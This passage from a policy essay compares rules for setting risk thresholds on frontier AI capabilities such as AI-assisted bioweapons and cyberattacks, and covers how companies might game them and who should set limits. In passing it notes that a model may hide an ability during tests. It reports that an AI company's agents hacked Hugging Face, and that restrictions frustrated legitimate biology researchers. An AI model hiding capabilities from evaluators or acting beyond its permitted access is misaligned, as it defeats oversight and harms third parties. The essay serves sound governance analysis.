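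Such a study would probably lead to safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that an update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* reports that the new model gave 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult test cases reviewed by independent clinicians. If deaths also fell by 52%, the invented toll would drop from 1,250 to 600, below the limit of the expected-deaths rule. But deaths might not fall by the same percentage, because a better answer does not necessarily save a life.

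### From a tolerable risk to a capability test

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contains the closest published proposal to the two-stage rule. Companies would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that risk threshold to help set capability thresholds. They would rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about particular models.

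Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk. They point out that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, the extra heart-attack deaths would be by far the greater loss. This is a strong argument against the multiplier rule.

Righetti's model can show how the conversion from risk to capability might work. With a baseline of 0.15% and a limit of 0.2 added percentage points, AI may raise the chance of an epidemic to 0.35%, a multiplier of 2.33. Suppose that AI helps everyone except biology PhDs and makes nobody more willing to attack. The formula used earlier for the laboratory trial then gives:

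2.33 = 0.74 + 0.26 × multiplier for laboratory success

The multiplier for laboratory success is about 6, so a company would have to act if its model made amateurs six times as likely to succeed. A trial can measure this increase without anyone estimating the number of would-be terrorists.

That number still matters, however, because the baseline used to set the threshold depends on it. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%:

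| Baseline chance of an epidemic | Largest permitted multiplier for an epidemic | Largest permitted multiplier for laboratory success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 11 | 39 |
| 0.15% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 1.4% | 1.14 | 1.5 |

In the trial of mid-2025 models, the upper estimate of the multiplier for laboratory success was 2.35. Those models would pass at the first two baselines but might fail at the third.

Because estimates are this uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to notify a regulator, who could have the power to veto a release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if the capability had large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is sensible when the evidence is weak, but a company that dislikes an estimate could easily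 use either reason as an excuse to disregard it.

### Do companies claim too much confidence?

Some critics think companies should put many more numbers on their risks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It gives the writers' views, not necessarily the institute's. The essay reviews five company frameworks, the latest from March 2025. None specified how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, and none provided for assigning any probabilities.

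They also object that companies treat test results as the upper limit of what a model can do. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may later get more out of it, or the model may hide an ability. Suppose one in five new models has a dangerous capability, and tests miss a tenth of those but never raise a false alarm. About 2.4% of the models that pass would then be dangerous. A framework that reports only a pass leaves out this risk.

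Their demand for estimates is reasonable even when the estimates are guesses, because a company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable. But they also believe that building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. On that view, any plausible limit under the catastrophe rule would forbid building it. Their deepest disagreement with AI companies is therefore about the probability of disaster, and choosing a different rule would not settle it.

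### What numbers can leave out

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski worries that regulators already rely too much on numbers. She argues that regulating a technology through its risks usually means trying to fix it so that people can use it, instead of asking whether they should use it at all. Few of the AI laws and proposals she examined would ban any use, and none would set up a true licensing system.

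The analysis can also leave out harms that are hard to measure. Kaminski cites the observation that American nuclear regulators refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Regulating AI and biological weapons by expected deaths could run into the same problem, since the number of would-be attackers is among the least certain inputs in Righetti's model.

Her other main objection is that a technical figure can conceal a political choice. When regulators used animal studies to set limits for carcinogens in food, they converted the results to people using a factor of 100 that scientists had not derived from evidence. The limit of 1,000 deaths in the expected-deaths rule is also a political choice. So is counting deaths while ignoring discrimination or loss of privacy, which none of the four rules covers well.

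Kaminski's criticism applies most strongly to limits presented as scientific findings. A legislature that openly debated a figure of 1,000 deaths would avoid some of that criticism. She also notes that American regulators keep new medicines and nuclear reactors off the market until someone shows that they are safe enough. If AI regulators did the same, a company could not cite the lack of an estimate as a reason to release a model.

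### Is the biological danger overstated?

Several writers think the fear of AI-assisted biological attacks is exaggerated. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw approvingly quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and stresses how hard it is to build biological systems that work. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience and concluded that near-term AI may change the difficulty of making biological weapons less than people think. She reports that attacks are rare partly because these weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons.

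Those two reasons have different implications for the rules. If few people attack because the weapons are of little use to them, AI may not make them more willing, and expected deaths would then stay low whatever the multiplier. If people who want to attack cannot make the weapon, AI that made it easy could multiply the risk many times. The rarity of past attacks does not by itself show which reason matters more.

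Two specialists quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* say that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves governments and terrorist groups under-examined. If they are right, Righetti's figures leave out an important part of the danger.

A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, though they cannot invent one from scratch. In 2022, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked, and by 2025 about half did. He expects the team needed to engineer a dangerous virus to keep getting smaller and cheaper.

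Reassuring assessments can also go out of date quickly. In December 2024 a review by university researchers and staff at AI companies concluded that existing models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI thought its own models were approaching its "high risk" level. This is a company's judgement about capability and not evidence of an attack, but it is a good reason to repeat the study whenever models improve substantially.

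### How each rule can be manipulated

The easiest way to defeat the multiplier rule is to redefine the harm. A company can shrink the biological multiplier by counting natural pandemics alongside man-made epidemics. A campaigner can make the cyberattack multiplier enormous by counting only attacks that AI carries out without human guidance, because the baseline for those is close to zero. Comparing each model with the one before it also lets the risk rise gradually.

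Under the other numerical rules, a large risk can pass if it is divided into smaller parts. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. Koessler and colleagues explain that the regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company tested ten kinds of attack separately against the 0.2-point limit, it could add almost 2 points in total and still pass. Ten companies that each added 900 expected deaths would all satisfy the expected-deaths rule.

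The choice of period matters too. A one-year limit could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Companies can manipulate the two-stage rule in a different way, by exaggerating the benefits or the strength of their safeguards. A stricter rule would not necessarily prevent this. European officials interpreted a duty to reduce the risks of medical devices "as far as possible" as leaving no room for economic considerations. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that some consultants then told manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers still weighed costs, but regulators could no longer see how they did it.

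Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust the final estimate. Setting the limit before anyone estimates the risk also helps, though it gives companies a stronger motive to produce low estimates.

### Which rule is most sensitive to the baseline?

The answer depends on the kind of error. Suppose that would-be attackers are only a tenth as common as Righetti thinks. The multiplier stays at 7, so the multiplier rule still requires a ban. Added deaths fall to 1,200 a year, still just above the limit. But the added chance of a catastrophe falls to 0.09 percentage points, so the catastrophe rule now allows the capability.

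Now suppose he is right about the 1.05% risk with AI but the true baseline is 0.3% instead of 0.15%. The multiplier falls to 3.5, so the multiplier rule allows the capability. The added risk falls only from 0.9 to 0.75 percentage points, so the other two rules still require a ban. A ratio is therefore less reliable than a difference when only the baseline is wrong.

### The cost of a mistaken ban

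Suppose regulators see a 10% chance that AI coaching would add 12,000 deaths a year and a 90% chance that it would add none. At $9.1 million a life, a ban that worked perfectly would be worth about $11 billion a year on average. The ban would be a mistake if people lost more than that in medical research and other benefits.

The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that a combination of safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If so, a ban would prevent only the remaining tenth, worth about $1.1 billion a year. Regulators who ignored safeguards could approve a ban that cost several times what it was worth.

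Using the upper range of harm changes the result again. At the top of Righetti's 90% ranges, deaths rise from 35,000 to 305,000 a year, an increase of 270,000 if the same pessimistic assumptions hold with and without AI. The ban would then be worth about $25 billion a year even after safeguards. Using the upper range is the most questionable part of the two-stage rule, because a properly calculated average already includes the extreme outcomes. The best reason to use it is that a mistaken ban can usually be reversed, while a pandemic cannot. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue for a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible.

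The benefits lost depend on how much the ban covers. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, says that Anthropic's restrictions on biological work have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. A restriction on help with making dangerous viruses would hinder them much less than one on biology in general. Steph Guerra (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, proposes nine layers of protection because attackers could get round any one of them. Regulators who relied on several layers could make each less strict.

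### Banning a use, a release or development

A law could prohibit people from using a capability for certain purposes, stop a company from making it available, or forbid companies to develop it. OpenAI applied voluntary versions of all three restrictions in 2026, though none was a legal ban:

- It restricted uses. At launch, Astra was limited to defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, and OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.
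- It restricted release. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers Astra's most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.
- It restricted development. OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026).

A ban on harmful uses does little to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law by hacking or making weapons. It works better on businesses, which usually obey the law. Legislators could, for example, forbid companies from marketing an untested chatbot as a treatment for suicidal people without taking chatbots away from everyone else.

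Limiting release keeps a capability from most criminals while letting selected defenders use it. But it does not prevent harm from unreleased models. One such model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not know about until a week later (Fortune). Collman and colleagues similarly criticise Anthropic's 2025 framework because it sets standards for deployment and security but none for training.

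A ban on development would prevent such accidents if companies obeyed it. It would also sacrifice the most benefits, because the programming skill that lets a model repair security flaws may also let it exploit them. Regulators would therefore need evidence that safer testing and restricted release could not control the danger.

Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot recall the copies, so the crucial decision is whether to release it. The safeguards in the experts' forecast included keeping models' inner workings private, so regulators could not assume the same nine-tenths reduction for an open model. Defenders of open release can fairly ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models. Regulators would also have to count the value of letting outsiders study and adapt it.

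A ban aimed at general chatbots might miss the more important biological tools. The researcher in War on the Rocks says specialised design tools matter more than general models and cost far less to make, so slowing the leading general models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. He thinks screening orders for synthetic DNA is the clearest way to intervene.

### Who may set the limit?

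OpenAI currently defines its Critical threshold, decides whether a model has reached it and chooses the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections before releasing Astra widely. Even if all these decisions were right, OpenAI profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limit.

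Regulators cannot simply copy a risk threshold from another industry. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery may never reach the developer.

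Scientists also cannot settle the matter alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Even with one, deciding how many deaths to accept in return for new medicines would be a choice about values. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want both regulators and the people affected to have a say in such choices.

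It would be sensible for elected legislators to set the limit after public consultation, and for independent assessors to estimate whether a capability exceeds it. Companies would supply the evidence, because they know their models best, but would not have the final say. This arrangement would still be inadequate for harms that can cross borders, because American legislators can decide what risk Americans should accept, but most of the people a pandemic would kill live elsewhere and cannot vote for them.
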